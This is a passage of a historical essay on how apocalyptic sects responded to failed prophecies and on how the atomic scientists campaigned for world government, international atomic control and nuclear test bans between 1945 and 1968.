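In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of an American Pentecostal group called the Church of the True Word. Its members believed that their prophet, Mrs Shepard, had foretold an imminent nuclear war. They built shelters 50 miles from a city they expected to be hit, and on 4 July 135 people went into them. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 103 stayed underground for 42 days.

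When they came out, Mrs Shepard asked whether they had had victory, and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" J. Gordon Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) describes how they then reread the prophecies and decided that God had never promised an immediate attack, but had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. Their belief stayed firm, but they did not try to win converts, although reporters gave them plenty of opportunity. Kelly cites the study as failing to find either lasting conviction or recruiting, but in Balch's account only the recruiting was missing.

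Balch and his co-authors studied an offshoot of the Baha'i faith in Missoula, Montana, with its leader's permission. The leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter, and some had run up large debts to prepare. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions. In the main shelter, 5:55 passed without comment. Many people slipped out, and at about 8:30 a large party went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May, but both conviction and recruiting declined. The sect survived, however, and *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes the group's history.

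Balch and colleagues conclude that the social situation when a prediction fails matters more than individual psychology. Jensen's followers were scattered among separate shelters and had no agreed explanation for several days. Mrs Shepard's shelters were linked by intercom, and she gathered everyone within hours after they came out. A group is probably more likely to survive if its members are together and get an explanation quickly.

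### From the Great Disappointment to a church

The Millerites called 22 October 1844 the Great Disappointment. Some chose new dates, including one in 1854, but fewer people believed each successive date. Others still expected Christ to return soon but stopped setting dates.

Hiram Edson, who led the Adventists of Port Gibson, New York, explained the failure differently. The next morning, he prayed with the believers who had stayed with him, then set out to comfort others. On the way he concluded that Miller had the right date but the wrong event. He now believed that the sanctuary in Daniel's prophecy was in heaven, and that on 22 October Christ had entered its inner room to begin work he had to finish before returning to earth. This explanation kept Miller's calculation intact, and no one could check it.

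Edson's reading became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventists. For several years many of them believed that God would no longer save those who had rejected the warning. This left few people to convert, so the group did not begin with the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory would suggest. Melton's claim that most Millerites gradually accepted Edson's solution is hard to believe, because he estimates that there were 50,000 Millerites, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church had only about 3,500 members when it was formally organised in 1863. It now has more than 20 million, nearly all as a result of later missionary work. The church still teaches that Christ will come soon, but it sets no date, and it runs hospitals and universities that have to plan decades ahead.

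A movement that expects the end may fail to plan for its own future. The Catholic Apostolic Church, founded in Britain in the 1830s, expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855. It outlived those dates by generations, but according to Conway Hall it died out because it had made no plans for appointing new clergy.

### New dates and invisible events

Melton argues that groups may at first blame an error in calculating the date, but that those that survive usually come to believe the event happened invisibly, which he calls spiritualisation. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at 64 that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She died without giving birth. George Turner told her followers that God had taken the child to heaven from the womb, and most of them stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost credibility when he did not. His successor,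 John Wroe, taught that the return would follow a period of testing of unknown length.

A new date restores the excitement but exposes the group to another failure. Harold Camping combined a later date with a reinterpretation of the failed one. After 21 May 2011 passed, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place that day and that the physical end would still come on 21 October. The following March he admitted that he had been wrong to set dates at all.

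The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed predictions, including those for 1925 and 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, an article on their chronology, attributes their changes of date more to new readings of the Bible than to failed predictions. The two causes are hard to separate, because a failed prediction gives believers good reason to reread the Bible. Kelly cites two studies that found the failures reduced the Witnesses' recruiting.

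### How often do groups survive?

Melton wrote that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". Dawson (1999) surveyed the published cases and found every combination, from groups that survived and began to recruit to groups that did neither. He thought that many groups survive, but he used a generous standard, counting Martin's group as having survived "for a time" and a Japanese group as having survived "barely".

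Groups that dissolve leave fewer records, so published cases probably exaggerate how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Suppose prophecies fail in 100 groups, and 80 of the groups dissolve within a year. If scholars later find 15 of the 20 survivors but only five of the groups that dissolved, three-quarters of the known cases will be survivors, although only one in five groups survived.

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that dissolution is the most common outcome even among the published cases. He reports that of the five groups Melton used as examples of survival, two broke up at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. This is good reason to reject Melton's generalisation. But small religious groups often dissolve without any failed prophecy, so researchers would need to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups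 that made no prediction to measure the damage a failure does.

Believers who stay usually seem to respond first by reinterpreting the prediction, even in groups that soon collapse. Movements also commonly set new dates, but support for these tends to shrink with each failure. Small groups probably dissolve more often than not, though nobody has a reliable rate. Few movements become lasting institutions, but those that do have the most members and the best archives, so people remember them. The evidence that recruiting surges after a failed prediction is poor.

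Kelly also finds that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's private revelations. Miller's followers could decide that he had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust the book, whereas Martin's followers had only her word for the flood.

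## Why did the atomic scientists call for world government, and why did they not get it?

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the University of Chicago warned the American government that atomic bombs would start an arms race and expose every large city to sudden destruction. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Over the next two years, many of their colleagues joined them in calling for an authority with power over nations. Unlike Dorothy Martin's messages, most of the atomic scientists' claims about the bomb could be checked by physicists in other countries, though nobody could check their political conclusion in the same way.

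### From physics to politics

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired the Chicago committee that wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report first argued that keeping American results secret would protect the country for only a few years, because scientists in Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union already understood the basic facts of nuclear power. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very likely to find some. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

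The committee also saw no adequate defence. A bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, 6% of which reacted, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and could destroy about three square miles of a city. An enemy who could use ten tons of such material in a surprise attack might destroy 500 square miles. The only protection the committee could think of was to scatter the country's industry and population until no area of that size was worth attacking. Its members acknowledged this would be staggeringly difficult.

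A larger stockpile would not keep the United States safe either. An enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps after hiding bombs in American cities, and the threat of retaliation might not deter him because surprise would give him such an advantage. An arms race was therefore likely to lead to war. If secrecy, defence and superior numbers all failed, protection could "only come from the political organization of the world".

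The claims about secrecy, rivals and defence depend largely on physics and engineering, which the committee knew well. But the claim that an arms race leads to war is a forecast of how governments will behave. A panel of four senior physicists conceded this limit in the same month, writing in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. The panel saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in the war. Franck's committee had wanted to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island, because it believed other nations would not trust a country that used the bomb without warning and then offered to give it up.

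### The campaign after Hiroshima

Once the bomb was public, its makers could campaign openly. In November 1945, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945), 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT called for international control of the atom. The following March, *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946) collected essays by leading physicists and others in a 79-page book that cost a dollar. Its title meant that nations would either unite or destroy one another. In it, Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to New York. The original edition sold 100,000 copies, according to The New Press's page on its reissue.

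In May 1946 Albert Einstein became chair of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group that raised money for the campaign. That November the Committee set out to raise $1 million to teach the public six "statements of fact", which appear in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). Its members stated that:

1. Countries could now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs would become more destructive.
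2. No military defence existed, and none was to be expected.
3. Other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves.
4. Preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order.
5. If war broke out, the combatants would use atomic bombs and destroy civilisation.
6. The only solution was international control of atomic energy and, "ultimately", the elimination of war.

Einstein (1947) wrote more briefly in a letter to donors that "there is no secret and there is no defense". But the Committee was wrong to present all six statements as facts. Physicists could vouch for the third, but readers had less reason to trust them on the fifth, which was a forecast about war, or the sixth, which was a judgement about politics.

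### World government or atomic control?

The scientists proposed two remedies. International control would cover only atomic energy and leave governments their armies and ordinary weapons, while a world government would take over the armies as well. Franck and his colleagues thought the bomb was the strongest argument yet for an authority that could prevent all use of force, but they also thought a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could avert destruction without such an authority.

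Four scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb, wanted a full world government. According to Inkstick, they wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, asking whether to establish it at once or let the new United Nations grow into it. They received more than 100 replies. Einstein had already called world government "the only salvation for civilization and the human race" in September 1945, as quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*.

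Supporters of world government argued that control of atomic energy alone would not survive a major war, because each side would start building bombs as soon as the fighting began. Some of their opponents agreed, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of the negotiations, reports that Groves thought the United States could give up the bomb only when someone could enforce a ban on war. He did not expect that to happen, so he wanted his country to have "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. He and Einstein agreed on the need for enforcement but disagreed about whether governments would ever submit to a higher authority.

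The Emergency Committee moved towards demanding world government. In a May 1947 memorandum, the physicist Leo Szilard, one of its founders, wrote that its members agreed on fundamentals, but that this became apparent only when someone put their views "in the proper terms" (Szilard, 1947). About a month later, according to TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* (1947), the Committee called for a "supranational government" and declared that "nothing less is realistic".

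### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The American government took up only the proposal for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants included David Lilienthal, former head of a public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer drafted most of their plan, which they finished in March.

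The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Nations could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", meaning mixed with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could seize them all if the system broke down.

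The consultants wanted the authority to own these plants because they did not think inspection would be enough. If a government could legally run its own enrichment plant, inspectors would have to prove that it was secretly using the plant to make bombs, whereas if only the authority could run one, the discovery of a national plant would reveal a violation. Acheson's committee wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that an organisation relying on a commitment to "outlaw" atomic war offered little hope of security.

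The plan had two serious weaknesses. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could remove the denaturing material, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on denaturing. The consultants also did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether it would destroy its existing ones or give them to the United Nations.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

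President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for Acheson's committee, and he changed its plan in four ways:

- He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack.
- He wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block it.
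- He left mining and refining to private industry.
- He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Baruch and the press focused on the veto, but the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought it almost irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. The survey mattered more. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

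On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two UN committees would then exchange information and oversee compliance, but the Security Council veto would remain, and each government would punish violations under its own laws. Like the American plan, Gromyko's would have required the other side to take the greater risk first, because the United States would have had to give up its bombs without any reliable way of detecting a secret Soviet factory.

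At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention amounted to a refusal.

### How support fell away

Support for international control had never been as deep as the scientists hoped. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October only 17% wanted control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use the bomb. Most people evidently agreed with the scientists that the secret would not last, but did not support their proposed response. Interest also faded quickly. Seven months after Hiroshima, the review of *One World or None* in TIME's Science section opened with the remark that some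 Americans had "almost forgotten the atomic bomb".

In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring led many people to worry more about losing secrets than about an arms race. Some scientists withdrew their support when they heard rumours that Congress would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey persuaded Truman that concessions were useless. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that by mid-1946 his administration was negotiating only for propaganda. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

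Soviet scientists opposed world government too. *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (1948), by Vavilov, Frumkin and two colleagues, attacked the idea as a cover for American domination. The Emergency Committee disbanded in 1951 because of the escalating Cold War, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Einstein Signs a Proclamation for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (2010).

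### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy will protect the United States for only a few years (Franck's committee, 1945) | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 | Right |
| Rivals may draw level in eight to ten years (Franck's committee, 1945) | In 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union | Wrong on numbers |
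| Countries can now make bombs cheaply and in large numbers (Emergency Committee, 1946) | The United States had about seven at the end of 1946, but thousands within ten years | Premature |
| There is no defence and none is to be expected (Emergency Committee, 1946) | No country can reliably stop a large missile attack | Right so far |
| If war breaks out, the combatants will use atomic bombs and destroy civilisation (Emergency Committee, 1946) | The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using them | Wrong as worded |
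| War will be inevitable once the Soviet Union can make bombs (Harold Urey, 1947) | The two countries never fought a nuclear war | Wrong |
| Only international control can solve the problem (Emergency Committee, 1946) | Countries have avoided nuclear war without it, though the danger remains | Unproven |

The scientists were most accurate about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, which was the question they knew most about. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years. He believed the United States could control nearly all the world's high-grade uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Few people challenged him, because he had access to more secrets than anyone else. Franck's committee reasoned from what physicists everywhere knew, and its estimate was far closer. Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team,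 did shorten the work, but their success was also a failure of secrecy.

Urey, a chemist and vice-chairman of the Emergency Committee, was less accurate. In the summer of 1947 he predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile in eight years, or sooner if "they were lucky", but the first Soviet test came only two years later. His more important error was to treat war as the certain result.

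Franck's committee considered whether fear of retaliation would prevent an attack and decided it might not, because surprise gave the attacker such an advantage. That was a reasonable worry while each side had a few bombs at known bases. It became less reasonable after 1960, when submarines began to carry nuclear missiles that could survive a first strike. But the scientists could have questioned their conclusion well before then, since the American strategist Bernard Brodie was already arguing in 1946 that the certainty of retaliation could deter an attack.

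The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against Urey's claim, but much weaker evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% in every year since the Soviet test, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years would be about 2%. At 1% a year, it would be about 46%. So the record makes a very high annual risk unlikely but is compatible with a risk that no sensible government would accept. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments feared they were losing control of events, is better evidence that the danger was real.

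### Why the negotiations failed

Soviet unwillingness is probably the most important reason the scientists did not get world government. Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Stalin wanted his own bomb and does not seem to have feared an arms race, whereas Franck's committee had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent agreement.

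Still, even a less ruthless Soviet leader would have had reason to hesitate. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could then have destroyed them. The proposed authority would also have worked under the United Nations, where the United States and its allies had a majority. Redrafting the plan could not easily have removed either problem.

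The United States insisted on keeping its bombs until the final stage of the plan, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs while others opened their mines and laboratories. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker one, partly because they expected American superiority to last for decades. If they had believed that the monopoly would end in 1949, failure would have looked much worse to them. But this is a better explanation of why the Americans bargained so little than of why Stalin refused. Nobody offered him a fairer plan, so nobody can be sure how he would have answered, but the evidence suggests that he would have kept building his bomb.

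The scientists also made political mistakes. They spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic law on atomic energy, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and more skilful campaigners might have prevented it. The diplomat George Kennan, after meeting some of them that summer, called them "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in politics. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement, because the underlying conflict would have remained.

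Finally, the campaign relied heavily on fear, which could support opposite policies. A voter who feared atomic war might want to share control of the bomb, or might want his own country to have the most bombs. The second response became more attractive after the spy scandal. Fear also provided no way to reach an agreement. When the Emergency Committee called for world government in 1947, Einstein estimated that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, which TIME's reporter drily noted "seemed to be argument enough". The estimate was a reason to want a world government, but Stalin had no new reason to accept one.

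### Was it a mistake to ask for so much?

The case against the scientists starts with the phrase "nothing less is realistic", because showing that the world needed a new government did not show that it could have one. In the formula, *L* was enormous, but *r*, the share of the loss that the campaign could prevent, was close to zero if Stalin was bound to refuse. Enforcement was another problem, since an authority strong enough to disarm a great power against its will would have to be ready to fight the war it was created to prevent. By insisting that there was only one solution, the scientists also risked making more modest agreements look pointless.

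In the scientists' defence, 1945 was an unusually good time to ask for world government. Governments had just founded the United Nations after the worst war in history, and many people thought that ordinary politics had failed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it "amazing" that the debate got as far as it did. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had formally proposed to place its most powerful weapon under an international body, on terms far more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. The scientists could not know Stalin's intentions, and the campaign required little of its supporters, who gave time and money but did not have to kill their cattle or leave their crops in the ground. A smaller request, such as a simple ban on the bomb, would not necessarily have been better. It would have been easier to sign, but it would have left each side afraid that the other was cheating.

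Asking for international control in late 1945 and early 1946 was reasonable, even though it probably had little chance. The scientists had good evidence that the American monopoly would be short, and negotiating would be far harder once the Soviet Union also had bombs. The demand for world government in 1947 is much harder to defend. By then the Soviet Union had refused to let an international body run its uranium mines, and the Emergency Committee responded by asking for a world government that would command the Soviet army as well.

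## What did the atomic scientists achieve with smaller aims?

In the autumn of 1945, before governments had begun to negotiate over international control, the atomic scientists stopped Congress from passing a law they thought would leave atomic energy under army control. Over the next twenty-five years, some of them worked for other limited goals, above all an end to nuclear testing. They advised governments on how to detect cheating, talked unofficially to Soviet colleagues, and tried to rouse the public. Historians disagree about how much these efforts changed policy and how much governments would have done anyway.

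### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill on 3 October 1945, with President Truman's support. It proposed a part-time commission to control all atomic research and materials, and a powerful full-time administrator, who could be a serving officer. Scientists who disclosed information without permission would face fines and prison. May allowed one day of hearings, at which General Groves and other supporters testified.

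Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists lobbied in Washington and set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions supported them. May conceded a second day of hearings, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator looking for a cause, then introduced a bill much closer to what the scientists wanted.

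The scientists were probably decisive in defeating the May–Johnson bill. They led the opposition to it when the president, the army and the committee chairman all backed it in early October. The Federation of American Scientists has an interest in claiming, in *Our History*, that it was "instrumental", but the historian Alex Wellerstein also calls the scientists "a formidable lobby" (Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*). They needed allies in the Senate, and they were not united, since Oppenheimer "halfheartedly supported" the bill, according to Time. They also exaggerated how much the two bills differed, since May–Johnson would also have created a nominally civilian commission.

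### Civilian control, with more secrecy

According to the American Physical Society, the scientists had argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the world needed international control. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, achieved only the first of these aims. The Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilian commissioners, took over the army's laboratories and bomb factories, and the president had to approve bomb production at least once a year. Under Truman, the commission also kept almost all the finished bombs. The armed forces took custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onwards but still needed presidential authority to use them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

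McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that legislators found it hard to separate the two. Then, in February 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for openness collapsed. The final Act, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, restricted nearly all information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document. A person who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face execution.

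The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed strict security rules and required the FBI to investigate anyone who needed access to secret data. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's conclusion that the Act relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, summarized it better in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* as "terrible but not as bad as it might have been." He objected to the security rules and to a military liaison board that could demand the commission's information without sharing its own. In 1954 the civilian commission that the scientists had fought for withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) links the end of his career as an adviser to his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

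### The break with Britain

The Act stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with its allies, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate on it. Congress had not seen the wartime agreement when it passed the Act, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act."

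In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The McMahon Act gave them another reason, but it probably did not decide the matter. British government historians point out in *The decision to build a British atomic bomb, 8 January 1947* (2022) that Churchill had told Parliament in November 1945 that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody had challenged him. More clearly, the Act made Britain repeat expensive work it could hardly afford. Congress loosened the rules slightly in 1951, and the two countries resumed full cooperation on weapons in 1958.

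The scientists did not intend the breach, since they had wanted less secrecy. But by defeating the May–Johnson bill they reopened debate over the law's terms, and the spy scandal broke before Congress had settled them.

### Fallout and the public

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them later died. A military analysis found that a bomb of this size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

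The Atomic Energy Commission denied that nuclear testing harmed people's health. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Britain who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that the Americans had greatly understated the radioactivity. His findings received wide coverage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Other scientists studied strontium-90, which the body absorbs like calcium, so children who drank contaminated milk stored it in their bones. Researchers in St Louis collected thousands of children's baby teeth to measure it. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling published a petition for a test ban signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

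Later research supports the scientists. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The added risk to any one person was small, but the harm was already happening and researchers could measure it, unlike the harm from a future nuclear war.

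The public campaign clearly affected Eisenhower's government. In a private meeting in 1954 he complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States". Neither man was speaking to voters, so these remarks are good evidence that world opinion influenced them. World opinion also gave Dulles an argument against officials who wanted to keep testing. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, a comparison of protest under three presidents, identifies such disputes inside the government as one of four ways activists can affect policy.

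### Could anyone hide a nuclear test?

Eisenhower would not agree to a nuclear test ban unless he could detect Soviet cheating, so he needed scientists' advice. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that a ban was technically possible to verify and would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of weapon. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and a moratorium began that autumn.

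Technical advice also caused delay. According to Physics Today, Khrushchev at first resisted expert talks, arguing that scientists could not solve political problems. In January 1959, the Americans announced that, according to new data, underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. But Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, also argued that a government could muffle an underground explosion. Politicians on both sides of the testing debate could therefore cite a famous physicist just as easily.

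The talks stalled over how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could visit each year. The Americans first asked for about 20 visits, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. By early 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. The table shows what these numbers would mean if inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random and every visit to a test site revealed the test.

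| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

Inspectors would be more likely to catch a secret test if they chose the most suspicious tremors, and even a modest chance of exposure might deter a government. Kennedy was willing to accept six visits, or even five. But Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". More accurate instruments could reduce the number of visits the Americans needed, but Khrushchev would still have had this reason to refuse them.

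### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

Since 1957 Rotblat and others had organised private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. These were called the Pugwash meetings, after the Nova Scotia village that hosted the first. Scientists attended as individuals, so they could explore compromises without committing their governments. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, which would record tremors inside each country and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three of these "black boxes", and official negotiators discussed automatic stations the following month, as the U.S. Department of State's *January 1963* shows.

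The political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses such cases in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to argue that scientists' contacts across borders changed Soviet policy. He argues that few people could reach a Soviet leader, but that the leader, once persuaded, could act quickly, with less opposition than an American president would face.

The timing partly supports him. But an American government panel had already suggested unmanned stations in 1959, so Pugwash's main contribution was probably to show that respected Soviet scientists would accept them. The boxes did not produce a treaty, because the two governments still disagreed about inspections, and the ban they signed that summer did not use the boxes. In October 1963 the Pugwash (1963) newsletter carried an item headed "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" in its section on how outsiders saw Pugwash.

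### Who deserves credit for the treaty of 1963?

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in the next sixteen months. But on 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, the political scientist John Mark Hansen counts test bans among the scientists' successful campaigns.

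According to the Wilson Center, the historian Lawrence Wittner attributes both the 1958 moratorium and Kennedy's decision to sign the treaty to pressure from public opinion and activists. He also emphasises the role of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, an American group opposed to testing. In an essay on ZNetwork, Wittner writes that Cousins eased Khrushchev's suspicions of Kennedy and persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech in June 1963, part of which Cousins wrote. Pietrobon (2016) confirms from White House recordings and new documents that Cousins visited Khrushchev twice on Kennedy's behalf, but describes Cousins's role as small. A reviewer in New Politics who sympathises with Wittner thinks he sometimes overstates what the movement achieved.

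Other historians stress what the governments wanted for themselves. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and made an agreement more urgent. Kennedy feared that China would soon have a bomb, and hoped that a treaty would isolate it. Khrushchev was worried about a West German bomb and was quarrelling bitterly with China. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to embarrass the Chinese.

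These motives explain the timing better than protest does. People had been protesting for years, and the Americans had suggested a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea until late spring 1963. The missile crisis cannot fully explain his change of mind either, because he held out for months after it. The worsening quarrel with China and Kennedy's speech came closer in time to his decision.

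Protest may help explain why leaders who wanted to reduce tension chose a test ban, and why the treaty dealt with fallout. But they could also have chosen those terms because nobody could agree on how to inspect underground tests. The evidence for public influence is stronger in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 after years of campaigning and a large effort by the White House. Scientists and activists probably did not cause the agreement by themselves, but they had made a ban popular and worked out its technical limits before the leaders were ready to sign one.

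### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The scientists' influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is much harder to show. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civil nuclear plants. In return they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

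According to the publisher's description on Margins, Wittner argues that the protest movement led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as the test ban. But the proposal came from Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, who began pressing for it at the United Nations in 1958. The superpowers had their own strong reasons to keep the bomb from other countries, and China's first test in 1964 made the problem more urgent. Pugwash scientists discussed the subject, and physicists developed the methods inspectors needed to measure nuclear material and find out whether any was missing, but that does not show that scientists persuaded governments to sign.

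In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number down, as did American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own. The treaty was also easier to write because a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) finds no equivalent division in artificial intelligence. But the treaty depends on inspecting national plants, which Acheson's consultants had thought inadequate in 1946, and both Iraq and North Korea ran secret weapons programmes after joining it. Wellerstein thinks this record shows that Bernard Baruch was right to demand clear rules on punishing violators.

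### Why governments accepted these terms

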